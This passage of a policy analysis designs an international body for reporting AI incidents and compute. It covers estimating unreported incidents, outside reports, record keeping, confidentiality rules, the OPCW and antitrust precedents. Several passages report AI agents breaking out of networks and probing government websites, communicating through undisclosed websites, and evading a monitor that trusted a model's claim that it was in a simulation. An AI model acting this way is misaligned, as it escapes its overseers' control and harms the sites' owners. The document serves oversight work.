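| Estimate | 14 × 10 ÷ 7 = 20 | 26 × 10 ÷ 1 = 260 | 40 × 20 ÷ 8 = 100 |

The lists still contain 40 and 20 incidents, with 8 on both, but the estimate of 100 is now only about a third of the true total. Seven of the eight matches are conspicuous events, which makes the developer's reporting look far more complete than it was. Estimating conspicuous and quiet incidents separately gives the right answer here, but the estimate for quiet incidents depends on a single match, and one more would cut it from 260 to 130.

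The lists can also influence each other. Google disclosed the Gemini intrusions because a journalist had asked about them, so if they appeared on both lists, the match would not be evidence of how thoroughly Google reports. Counting such matches makes the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high, for example if researchers deliberately skip incidents that the developer has already published. The body should record how each party first learned of an incident, exclude matches where one list took the incident from the other, and normally present the result as a rough minimum.

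### Routes that do not start with the developer

To build a second list, the body needs information from outside the company. In 2026, for example, the AI research organisation Transluce reported that an OpenAI agent had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, OpenAI was still investigating that report but confirmed incidents involving two other federal agencies. OpenAI said none of the incidents was a breach.

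Transluce also found suspicious activity on websites linked to the Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* reports that Transluce could not establish that OpenAI's agents were responsible. A website's owner can see that something odd happened but often cannot tell whose agent did it. Without a way to identify agents, the body could not put these events on any developer's list.

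The World Health Organization (WHO) faces a similar problem when a government keeps quiet about an outbreak. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, the WHO can act on unofficial reports, such as those from doctors or newspapers. It asks the government to verify them, and the government must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger justifies it, the WHO may share the information with other countries.

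An AI data body could do much the same. After a credible outside report, it would ask the developers whose agents might be involved to check their records. Each would have a few days to confirm, deny or say it was still investigating, and the body would publish the answers after a fixed period. For Transluce's unexplained cases, it could ask every large developer at once.

Developers would reasonably worry about rumours, including ones that rivals start, so the body should require some evidence, such as a server log, before it sends a request, and should keep the matter private until the first deadline passes. The larger weakness is that a voluntary body would lack the treaty that makes the health regulations binding on states. It could make answering a condition of membership, but if a company outside the body did not reply, the body could only publish that fact.

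Most people who run into a problem will not think to contact an international body. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 per cent of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26 per cent the manufacturer and only 10 per cent a public authority. For AI, the equivalent of the shop is the company whose app the customer uses, so the body should also collect the complaints those companies receive.

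FLARE-AI, a free tool launched in July 2026, is meant to make it easier for outsiders to report flaws in AI systems. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes a survey of 12 existing reporting systems, which used different categories and rarely shared information. A researcher who finds a weakness in several companies' models may take a day to fill in their separate forms. With FLARE-AI, the researcher answers six required questions, and up to 30 if more are relevant, then chooses which developers, security bodies and public databases should receive the report. At launch the tool was a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports.

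The tool accepts reports of flaws as well as incidents, and the body should count the two separately because a flaw may never have caused an incident. It should also give each report a single number that every recipient uses, since a flaw reported to five recipients could otherwise be counted five times. Sending the same report to a developer and a public database would probably get the flaw fixed sooner, but it would also put the report on both lists, which would make the estimate of missing incidents too low.

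### Records and investigators

Outsiders can suggest where to look, but investigators need records to settle most questions about what an agent did. Without the original transcripts, Anthropic could not have rerun its models or corrected its first explanation. Companies may be tempted to keep fewer records, since Wei and Heim report that firms afraid of lawsuits sometimes document incidents less thoroughly. A body that relies on records must therefore require developers to preserve them.

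Keeping all records for some months and flagged records for several years would be safer than keeping only the records of agents that could reach the internet. The narrower rule could greatly reduce the amount of data to store. OpenAI's search covered 50 petabytes, with AI selecting material for people to examine, and in Anthropic's wider search just 2 per cent of transcripts showed signs of internet access. But Anthropic's July search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of runs that turned out to have access.

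Software that searches the records can also make mistakes. Anthropic tested new monitoring software on its break-ins and found that it would have missed the one by Mythos 5, because it accepted the statement in the model's written reasoning that the environment was a simulation. An investigator should therefore start with what the agent did, such as the addresses it contacted and the files it changed.

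Outside investigators can check both the records and the developer's account of them. METR examined the Hugging Face attack and has signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four break-ins. The agreement, which initially runs for eight weeks, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Even preparing for the investigation was useful, because it led Anthropic to the fourth break-in. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* notes that on the day Anthropic announced this, a news report said independent investigators had found more rogue activity by OpenAI's agents than the company had disclosed. The agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate.

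These investigations are voluntary, and the developer has to agree to the terms. A developer with something worse to hide might choose a gentler investigator or not hire one. For the most serious incidents, the data body should choose the investigator from a list it has approved in advance, and pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to.

### Choosing a design

Wei and Heim divide the design of a reporting scheme into seven dimensions. For a data body that is not a regulator, these choices seem sensible:

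| Dimension | Options | Choice for an AI data body |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or holding companies accountable | Learning |
| Who sends and receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims, other outsiders, governments | Developers and governments report to the secretariat, and anyone else may |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | All three, with labels |
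| How far the risk went | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss, harm | Near misses and harm, with flaws on a separate list |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | A condition of membership for developers, voluntary for others |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | The secretariat knows which company reported; individuals may stay anonymous |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit, regulatory action | Sharing lessons and publishing rates, with outside investigation of the worst cases |

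Learning from incidents and holding companies accountable can conflict, and Wei and Heim find that few schemes manage both. Fear of penalties makes people less frank, but it can also do good. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10 per cent. A data body would therefore work best alongside a regulator that can punish companies using its own evidence.

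Either goal requires a careful definition of what must be reported. Some American states did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, so companies kept quiet even when the thieves had also taken the key. Consumer complaints fell by 13 per cent in states that closed this loophole.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026 from a non-profit research organisation, asks more of governments. It points out that existing laws did not reliably bring the year's incidents to light, and recommends that they:

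1. make developers report near misses;
2. cover incidents during training, testing and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something;
5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. try out safe harbours, to encourage early and candid reports;
7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and pass the lessons to the whole industry.

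The incidents in the chronology support most of this list. Several happened in tests, so a scheme that covered only products on sale would have missed them. The case for safe harbours rests partly on what people say they would do. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. A data body could adopt the recommendations on near misses and testing by itself, but it would need legislation to create a safe harbour or impose any duty on companies that refuse to join.

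Overload is a serious objection to collecting near misses. Suppose developers report 30 harmful incidents in a year. The hospital study found no harm in 82 per cent of reported incidents, or about 4.6 harmless incidents for each harmful one. At that ratio, there would be roughly 140 near misses. Another estimate that Wei and Heim cite puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events, which would mean up to 9,000. If each near miss took four hours of staff time, 140 would take about a third of one person's working year, and 9,000 would take about 20 people a full year.

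The body can keep the workload manageable by asking for full reports only on harmful incidents and the most dangerous near misses. For other near misses, a developer could send a few standard fields or a quarterly count by type, and staff could examine a random sample of the underlying records. The body would lose some detail, but it would not learn much from full reports either if it had a backlog of 8,000.

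Developers can also fairly complain about the burden of reporting the same event to so many authorities. Wei and Heim count at least 45 US federal requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, across 22 agencies. An AI data body should accept a copy of whatever a developer has already filed in Brussels or California and ask only for what is missing, above all the agent-hours. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center similarly takes a single report of an accident such as a chemical spill and passes it to the agencies concerned.

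## What should stay confidential, and from whom?

Sharing one report among several authorities saves a developer work, but each extra copy is one that somebody could leak or a court could demand. Before they report, companies will want to know who can read what they send. Some of their reasons for secrecy are better than others:

| Reason | Example | Does it deserve protection? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|
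| Trade secrets | How many chips an operator will install next quarter, and who will rent them | Yes, from rivals | Until rivals could no longer profit from it; perhaps a year for chip counts |
| Security of sites | Floor plans and network layouts | Yes, from nearly everyone | While the site operates |
| Unpatched weaknesses | Text that makes an agent ignore its limits | Yes, except from those it endangers | Until a fix exists, with a review after 90 days |
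| Personal data | The name of an engineer or a patient | Yes | Permanently, and the body should delete what it does not need |
| Embarrassment | A developer took months to notice a break-in | No | Only while the developer corrects factual mistakes |

Companies are unlikely to admit that they want to avoid embarrassment, and may cite one of the other four reasons instead. For example, an operator might say a data centre's location must stay secret for security, even though its cooling towers are visible in satellite images. The body should therefore ask whom publication would harm, how, and until when.

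The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate for the treaty banning those weapons, has a similar test. Under an OPCW (2017) policy, the organisation's head weighs the damage that disclosure could do, and any advantage it would give a particular firm or state, against the needs of inspection and the benefits of informing people. States may not use confidentiality to hide a breach of the treaty.

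There is still a case for promising to keep a company's name out of a near-miss report, even if being named would only embarrass it, because without that promise it might not report at all. But the body makes the promise in exchange for reporting, so it can end the arrangement if the company conceals other incidents.

### Levels of access

Different people need different parts of the same report:

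| Who | Compute | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | Chips, power and use at each site, for the staff who check them | The full report, with the company's name |
| Affected party | Entries about itself, such as chips it rents | Immediately: what the agent did, when, from which addresses, and what it took |
| Other reporters | What the public sees, on the same day | Technical details they need to fix the same weakness |
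| Governments | What the public sees; more only if the reporter agrees | Early warning of danger in their country |
| Public | Totals every quarter; each operator's total after a year | Lessons, rates for each developer, and named accounts of the worst cases |

Affected parties should be told first, because they may still have an intruder in their systems. Rivals can usually learn what they need without the company's name. For example, if a practice form fails to load and an agent submits the real one, other developers need to know how to prevent that, regardless of whose agent it was.

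### How a total can expose one firm

Publishing only totals sounds safe, but a total can reveal a lot when there are few firms. Suppose an industry has 100 units of compute. The largest firm has 60, the second has 30, and several small firms have 10 between them. The second firm subtracts its own figure:

100 − 30 = 70

It now knows that the largest firm has at most 70, which is within 17 per cent of the true figure of 60. An outsider knows only that no firm has more than 100.

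Statistical offices have a test for this, which sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a technical guide, recommends over the alternatives. Under the p% rule, a total is unsafe to publish if:

total − largest − second < p% of the largest

In the example, the left side is 10. At p = 20 the right side is 12, so the total is unsafe. At p = 10 the right side is 6, so it is safe. The value of p sets how closely the second firm may estimate the largest firm's figure.

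A total can reveal a firm's figure even when it passes common tests for publication. Many statistical offices publish any total with at least three contributors. Another common test checks only whether one firm dominates, for example by having more than 90 per cent of the total. In an example from sdcTools, a total of 100,000 includes 50,000 from one firm and 49,000 from another. It passes both tests, but the second firm can subtract its own figure from the total and estimate the first's to within 2 per cent.

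AI firms can estimate a rival's figure more accurately than subtraction alone allows, because Epoch AI and others publish estimates of how much compute each firm owns. If the second firm in the first example could estimate the small firms' 10 units to within 20 per cent, it would put them between 8 and 12, and the largest firm between 58 and 62. That range is within about 3 per cent of the largest firm's true figure, so the total would no longer be safe to publish, even at p = 10. The body should take published estimates into account when it applies the test.

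The body should also keep the value of p secret. If the second firm knew that p was 10, it could infer that 70 was at least 10 per cent above the largest firm's figure, because otherwise the body would not have published the total. The largest firm's figure could then be no more than 70 ÷ 1.1, or about 64. The body can explain the rule publicly and show the value of p only to its auditors.

The world total is easier to publish. Epoch AI estimates that five companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, which leaves 29 per cent for all other owners. Even if one of the five owned almost all of the 71 per cent, 20 per cent of its holding would be about 14 per cent of the world total. The other owners hold more than that, so the world total passes the basic test at p = 20 however the five divide their share. Totals for one country, or for one type of chip, could easily fail.

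Corrections can also reveal a firm's figure. If the body publishes a provisional total of 70 before the second firm files, then corrects it to 100, anyone can work out that the late firm had 30. The provisional total should therefore include an estimate for any missing firm, as Norway's did for missing oil stocks.

### Remedies and what they cost

The body can protect the largest firm in the example in several ways:

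| Remedy | Effect in the example | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Merge categories | Adding a region where other small firms have 40 units raises the second firm's upper limit from 70 to 110 | They cannot see either region separately |
| Delay | Rivals see the figure a year late, when the largest firm may have 150 | If compute grows 2.5 times a year, the figure shows only 40 per cent of the current total |
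| Publish a range | "80 to 120" raises the upper limit to 90 | A rise from 90 to 113, about one quarter's growth, would not show |
| Suppress the figure | Rivals get no total to subtract from | They lose this figure and usually at least one more |
| Compute on encrypted inputs | Nobody, including the secretariat, sees the 60 | Nobody can check the 60, and rivals can still subtract from the total |
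| Ask the largest firm's permission | The test now protects the second firm, and the total is safe at p = 20 | None, if the firm agrees |

If the body hides one region's total but publishes the world total and every other region's, readers can find the hidden total by subtraction, so the body must hide a second region's total too. Even then, readers may be able to narrow down the hidden totals. In a table from sdcTools, four figures are hidden in two rows and two columns. The hidden figures add up to 7 and 3 across the rows, and to 6 and 4 down the columns. The first hidden figure must be between 3 and 6, because its column adds up to 6 and the figure below it must be between 0 and 3.

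Computing on encrypted inputs can work by splitting each figure into random parts that add up to it. Each part goes to a computer that a different organisation runs:

| | Computer A | Computer B | Computer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest firm (60) | 25 | −10 | 45 |
| Second firm (30) | 8 | 40 | −18 |
| Small firms (10) | −3 | 6 | 7 |
| Sum | 30 | 36 | 34 |

The three sums add up to 100, but no computer has received a firm's real figure. A working system would use much larger random numbers. The method suits a data body badly because the secretariat could not compare the 60 with satellite images or power bills. It would better suit figures that firms refuse to show anyone, such as the share of their compute that goes to a particular kind of research.

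The body should first try merging small countries into regions and asking permission to publish, because users lose the least that way. Delay is also useful, but it is easy to extend. The body should therefore set each delay before it receives the data and publish a list of what it is holding back, with a release date for each item. Publication should then be automatic unless somebody shows a new and specific danger. Totals could appear the following quarter and each operator's figure after 12 months, if competition law allows. The lessons from an incident could appear once a fix exists, normally within 90 days. SAFE's draft, by contrast, provides for a preliminary report only "when appropriate", so the report might never be published.

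### How chemical companies let inspectors in

Many chemicals that could go into weapons also have ordinary uses, so the OPCW inspects commercial plants. Its policy sorts confidential information into three levels:

| Level | Damage if it leaked | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some | General reports on the results of inspections |
| Protected | Substantial | Unpublished production methods; inspection reports |
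| Highly Protected | Serious | Samples; photographs of the site; customer lists with the amounts each bought |

The state that supplies the information chooses its confidentiality level, and may put its yearly declaration in any of the three levels. A cautious official therefore has an incentive to choose the highest. An AI data body should itself set the level for each type of data and require reporters to justify a stricter one.

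Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, states routinely receive one another's declarations, even those with a high confidentiality classification. This helps them check that nobody is cheating, but the United States and China would be unlikely to exchange lists of their data centres on those terms. For compute, the body should give governments only totals unless they agree to share more.

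Managed access, which lets inspectors in while shielding unrelated secrets, would suit AI much better. India's authority for the convention, NACWC, says inspectors arriving at a plant get a briefing of up to three hours on its activities, safety rules and restricted areas. The plant can point out equipment and documents it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors may not record unrelated information they happen to see, and sensitive papers can stay locked up at the plant. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly count chips and check serial numbers without seeing the models or customers' files, and the detailed logs could stay on site.

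The annex also limits what the OPCW's staff can see. They get only the information their jobs require, and a state gets 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to confidential information about its territory. Where possible, the OPCW stores information in a form that does not identify the plant it concerns. Staff must keep secrets even after they leave. The OPCW's head can discipline those who leak and, for serious breaches, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them.

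A company whose secrets leak has less protection. Under the annex, the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff. A Confidentiality Commission settles disputes between a state and the OPCW, but a company would have to persuade its government to bring the case. The commission's 20 members serve in a personal capacity, according to the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025). Melono's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024) explains that they practise on invented disputes. An AI data body should let companies bring complaints directly and carry insurance so that it can compensate them for leaks.

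### The OPCW's record

The best-documented breach followed a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in 2018. An inspector who disagreed with the direction of the OPCW's investigation wrote his own assessment, which appeared on an activist website in May 2019. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), he had given university professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected material and exchanged drafts through his personal Gmail account. A second inspector had discussed confidential information with staff who had no need to know it. The investigators interviewed 29 people but could not establish who gave the website the assessment.

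Outsiders have also tried to break into the OPCW. In April 2018 four Russian intelligence agents tried to hack its wifi from a car park next door, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), a blog post that strongly defends the OPCW's findings on Syria. According to the OPCW (2023), a separate break-in, which it reported to its members in December 2021, reached a secure area of its headquarters, but states' confidential information remained protected. None of these incidents is known to have exposed a chemical company's trade secrets. That is encouraging for AI companies, although a company might never learn that a rival had seen its data.

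Secrecy also damaged the OPCW's credibility. The organisation did not name the experts it consulted on Douma and, as Al-Bab explains, expected people to trust their conclusions without seeing how they had reached them. Activists who thought rebels had staged the attack could then present the leaked assessment as suppressed truth. An AI data body should publish its reasoning, including serious disagreements among its staff, after removing companies' secrets. Employees who think their managers are hiding evidence could go to the complaints panel instead of leaking to a website.

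The body also needs to punish leaks fairly. An international employment tribunal later awarded the second inspector 20,000 euros because the OPCW had not followed due process when it censured him. The tribunal did not consider what had happened in Douma, but Al-Bab reports that people who deny the attack treated the ruling as proof that they were right.

### Courts, investors and governments

Companies and campaigners disagree about whether reporting makes lawsuits more likely. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says that incident reporting could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, replies that a company that takes part and fixes its problems has evidence that it acted reasonably. Both can be right,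 because the records would help a company that repaired a weakness after the first report and hurt one that reported the same weakness three times.

Placing the body inside an international organisation would give its files and staff some protection. For example, a 1946 convention makes the UN's archives inviolable, so police and courts in countries that accept the convention may not seize them. A private industry association has no such protection, and a new organisation would need a treaty or an agreement with its host country to get it.

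These immunities don't cover a company's own copy of a report, which a court can still order it to hand over. In 1961 the US Supreme Court let a regulator demand a paper company's copies of its census returns, although the law kept the Census Bureau's copies confidential. Congress protected the companies' copies a year later. AI companies would need similar laws in each country where somebody might sue them.

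Immunity can also be narrower than it looks. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that the World Bank's private-sector lending arm had only the immunity of a foreign government, which generally does not cover commercial activity. That is another reason for the data body not to sell advice.

Freedom-of-information laws generally do not bind an international organisation, but they can apply to a ministry that holds a copy of its data. California's exemption for incident reports does not protect a copy held by another government. The body could let officials read sensitive reports on its premises instead of sending them copies.

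Securities law can force a listed company to publish information that the data body would keep confidential. US rules adopted in 2023, for example, gave listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding it was important to investors. The data body's promise of confidentiality must therefore leave companies free to make such disclosures. The body should also ban its staff from trading shares in AI companies and chip makers.

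Governments may demand the raw data, citing national security. The body's charter should require it to refuse, even if the request comes from its host government, and to publish the number of requests it receives. The body should also avoid storing its files with a cloud operator that submits data to it. A government could still order a company in its own territory to provide the same information. The body can only make sure that joining it does not give other governments a new way to get that information.

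### Does secrecy shield the careless?

Accascina, the former UN official who criticised SAFE, proposes in his article for CircleID that the default should be "reports confidential, lessons public". He was once a pilot and filed a report with NASA's scheme after misunderstanding an instruction and clipping restricted airspace. Any pilot can read what others learned from such reports. For AI, the lessons could be tests and detection rules as well as written accounts. The Linux Foundation says that SAFE could publish these tests and rules for other organisations to use directly.

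One objection to confidentiality is that a careless developer could report the same failure every few months and never lose a customer. A reader commenting on Accascina's article argued that lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI companies the limited immunity that pilots get. He added that air traffic controllers can see a plane without waiting for the pilot's report, while an AI body would depend on what companies volunteered. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record, which is true, but that record would not help a customer choose between two developers.

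Secrecy can also hurt careful companies. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm caused by the least responsible one.

The rule is still a good default for near misses, which outsiders would rarely hear about otherwise. It is a poor one for serious harm. The body should name the developer when:

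- an incident kills or seriously injures somebody, or does major damage;
- the developer fails to tell the people affected;
- the same failure happens again after the developer said it had fixed it;
- the developer knowingly files a false report.

Publishing each developer's incident rate would also help customers. In any case, the body should not promise complete anonymity, because there are so few frontier developers. It can honestly promise only that it will not publish the name or hand over the report, except in the listed cases.

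Somebody has to decide when a lesson is too dangerous to publish. Accascina wants exceptions to publication to be narrow, documented, reviewable and time-limited, and says the company involved should not be the only judge. The company should have a few days to correct mistakes and point out specific risks. The head of the body should then decide, and the company, an affected party or any user should be able to appeal to the complaints panel. Nobody on the panel should work for the company or one of its rivals.

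Suppose a developer says that publishing a lesson would help attackers because 40 customers have not installed the fix. The head might allow another 30 days, tell those customers immediately, and announce that the body is withholding one lesson until a stated date. If the developer then asks for more time because publication would hurt its share price, the head should refuse.

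## What changes when the reporters are competing firms?

Unlike the governments that send oil figures to JODI, AI companies can be acquired and may have a share price to protect. These and other differences affect what a data body can ask for.

A legislature can order a company to report, as California's has done, while a state has to report to an international body only if it has agreed to. People can also sue a company that harms them, which makes the company careful about what it writes down. And companies can buy each other. If Alder bought Birch, two reporters would become one, and a regional total that had hidden both firms' figures might reveal the merged firm's. The body's agreements should bind anyone who buys a member, and the body should test its totals again after every merger.

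There are also few large AI companies, and their home governments back them. A government that can press a company to report can also forbid it to send data abroad. A body that asked a Chinese cloud operator for site figures would in practice be negotiating with the Chinese government.

Companies can also benefit greatly from one another's data, which gives them a reason to join but also to leave the reporting to others.

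### Why silence pays

Suppose five developers each have one incident report they could share. A report is worth 2 to each other firm, because it helps that firm avoid the same failure, but its author loses 3 in staff time and disclosed secrets. If all five report, each firm receives four reports worth a total of 8 and loses 3 by sharing its own, for a net gain of 5. A firm that stays silent while the others report receives the same 8 and loses nothing.

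| | Everyone may read | Only reporters may read |
|---|---|---|
| All five report | 5 each | 5 each |
| One stays silent | 8 for the silent firm, 3 for each of the others | 0 for the silent firm, 3 for each of the others |
| Nobody reports | 0 each | 0 each |

When everyone may read the reports, reporting leaves a firm 3 worse off whatever the others do. Firms that consider only their own interest will therefore all stay silent and gain nothing, although they could each have gained 5.

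Kolt and colleagues propose the rule in the right-hand column, under which developers receive information from other developers only if they contribute their own. Governments and independent experts, who do not compete with the firms, could also read the safety information. Under this rule, a firm that does not report earns 0, and it does better by reporting as long as enough other firms do.

That condition matters when reporting starts, because a firm that reports alone loses 3 and receives nothing in return. It loses 1 if one other firm reports and gains 1 if two others do. So at least three firms have to start together, and each needs some assurance that the others will.

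Restricting access doesn't ensure good reports either. A company could file a page of generalities at a cost of 0.5, receive a benefit of 8 and net 7.5, more than an honest reporter gets. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and auditors to help detect it.

Firms also differ in how much they learn from each other's reports. If the most advanced developer gains only 0.5 from each of four reports, its total gain is 2, which is less than the cost of writing its own. It will stay out even if that means it can't read the others' reports. This could be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic were missing from the alliance behind SAFE, though they may have had others.

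Kolt and colleagues also suggest a deposit that a developer pays before joining and gets back gradually as it takes part in good faith. If everyone may read the reports, a deposit of more than 3 makes honest reporting the better choice for a member. But a company can avoid the deposit by never joining, whereas a legal fine can apply to members and non-members. The fine must be large enough to account for the chance that a silent firm goes unnoticed. If the authorities discover one silent firm in four, the fine must exceed 12 to outweigh the 3 a firm saves by not reporting.

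### Lawsuits and reputation

The cost of reporting so far excludes legal claims and bad publicity. If each adds 3, a report costs the reporting firm 9, and every firm loses 1 even when all five report. Restricting access no longer helps, because a firm does better by staying out and getting 0. Withholding the reporting firm's name from readers could remove the cost of bad publicity and turn the loss into a gain of 2. A safe harbour that also removed the legal cost would bring the gain back to 5.

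The legal cost differs from the others because some of that money would go to people the AI system harmed. A safe harbour that stopped them from suing would leave them to bear the loss. It would be fairer to make the report inadmissible in court and let victims prove their case with other evidence.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has long faced reluctance from companies to share incident data. Its founder hoped that companies and governments would gather and share this data too. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that eight years later this has not happened in the way he hoped.

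McGregor thinks companies avoid writing incident reports more because of liability than indifference. A person who claims damages has to show a harm, and an incident report is a written record of one. In an American lawsuit, the other side can demand the company's documents and would look for a frank account of what went wrong. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 more lawsuits waiting on the result. McGregor says many companies instead keep user complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without the word "incident".

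McGregor bases this on his work with researchers and governments, not a survey, but it is consistent with the deterrents Kolt and colleagues listed. His advice to companies is less useful to a data body. He wants their lawyers to turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that does not increase liability, which could make one company's product safer while its competitors learn nothing. His observation about complaints and bug reports is more useful, because a data body could request those records as they are, with a form on which the company describes what the agent did without having to call the result a harm.

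McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because ways of sharing information about software weaknesses already exist and the politics are easier. He also welcomes H.R. 9333, a bill in Congress that would define the kinds of incident and begin with voluntary reporting. Starting with security would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it might have left out the false murder tip in Philadelphia, because the model did not break into any system.

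### What competition law punishes

Even companies that want to share data may worry about competition law. Rivals that know each other's prices and output can keep prices high without agreeing to, because each knows the others would match a price cut before it won many customers.

Two US Supreme Court cases from the 1920s set the precedent for data sharing among competitors. In *American Column* (1921), hardwood producers with about a third of national output sent their association daily reports of individual sales, as well as reports of their stocks and production. The association passed the details back to members and urged them not to produce too much. The Court ruled this illegal. In *Maple Flooring* (1925), it allowed another association to circulate average costs and summaries of past sales. The summaries no longer identified individual firms, buyers could read the statistics in trade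 journals, and the government had not shown that members used them to fix prices.

Europe's best-known precedent is the UK tractor register. Eight suppliers with nearly 90 per cent of the market tracked one another's sales by model and small area through vehicle registrations. The European Commission prohibited the exchange in 1992, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 1998. The Commission did not have to show that the suppliers had fixed prices, because with so few sellers the detail alone was enough to weaken competition. Rivals could see almost at once when a supplier won customers in a district. The Commission objected less to sharing industry totals and individual figures over a year old.

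The recent American case against Agri Stats is a closer parallel to an AI data body, because Agri Stats is an outside company that collects and checks its reporters' figures. It took data on prices, costs and output from the accounting systems of chicken, pork and turkey processors. The participating processors sold more than 90 per cent of the country's broiler chicken and turkey and 80 per cent of its pork, according to the advocacy group Economic Liberties.

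According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Agri Stats's sales reports matched each product with the most similar ones that competitors sold, then showed a processor how its price compared with the national average, how much more it could earn by charging that average, and where it ranked. A processor that ranked fifth out of six on price knew that a customer who objected to an increase would find few cheaper suppliers. Grocery stores and restaurants could not see these figures because Agri Stats refused to sell them its reports.

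The government's economist found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price the reports marked as low as to cut one marked as high. After allowing for other influences, he estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 per cent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 per cent when Agri Stats stopped reporting. Bacon prices rose by over 20 per cent when a bacon report began and fell by 8.6 per cent when it ended.

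Agri Stats argued that there was no empirical evidence of market-wide price rises and compared its reports to ordinary industry benchmarking, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). The judge refused to decide the case in Agri Stats' favour without a trial, but the two sides settled in May 2026, so the economist's estimates were never tested at trial. The bacon figures also don't show whether the effect outlasted the reports or something else was pushing prices up, because a price that rises from 100 to 120 and then falls by 8.6 per cent is still at about 110.

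In its antitrust settlement with the Justice Department, Agri Stats admitted nothing and agreed to pay the states $350,000 and accept a monitor for seven years (Mondaq, *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant*). Economic Liberties condemned the Justice Department for dropping the case. A federal court gave the settlement final approval in September (Clough, 2026, *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement*).

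The terms are the best recent guide to what American enforcers will accept:

| | Agri Stats before | Under the settlement | A sensible rule for AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Compared product by product | No sales reports | Collect no prices for chips, power or rented capacity |
| Detail | Named companies and plants | Mostly industry averages, or averages by quartile | Totals by region and type of chip |
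| Age | As little as 6 days | At least 45 days on average, and 90 for production decisions | Totals the following quarter, with at least the same delays |
| Contributors | Sometimes only two | At least three for most of the figures, none with over 70 per cent | The stricter test for disclosure through totals |
| Readers | Processors that took part | Any interested buyer in the United States, without having to supply data | Everyone, on the same day |

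The last row conflicts with the rule that only reporters may read the data. An official said in the Justice Department's announcement that when companies share information with their closest competitors but think it too sensitive for the wider market, that is "a significant red flag that competition is being harmed". The settlement binds only Agri Stats, but a group of cloud operators that exchanged chip counts and hid them from customers would look uncomfortably similar.

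The Justice Department also counts reliability as a danger. Competitors can act on shared figures with more confidence if a trusted third party has audited them. A data body that checks compute figures well enough to satisfy users therefore also makes those figures more useful to rivals. It should still check them as thoroughly, but publish them in less detail, after a delay, and to buyers as well as rivals.

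How long the body should delay publication depends on the industry. The Justice Department points out that figures several months old can still be current if companies renew their contracts only every six months or every year. An AI developer may rent a data centre for much longer than that, so its chip count could remain sensitive after 12 months. The body should therefore seek legal advice before it publishes any individual operator's figure.

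### What the authorities say now

From 1996 until the authorities withdrew it in 2023, American guidance generally protected a data exchange if it had at least five participants, none supplied more than 25 per cent of the data, and the data were aggregated and at least three months old. If only the five largest owners of AI compute reported, their average share would be 20 per cent, so any firm more than a quarter larger than average would have broken the limit. The Agri Stats terms follow the same structure with looser limits, but the law firm WSGR warns against treating them as a revival of the guidance.

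The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them, including on data sharing. Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* reports that the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia want each collaboration judged on its own facts. They oppose arrangements that leave buyers knowing less than sellers, and they oppose exceptions for particular industries. No replacement guidelines are known to have appeared by December.

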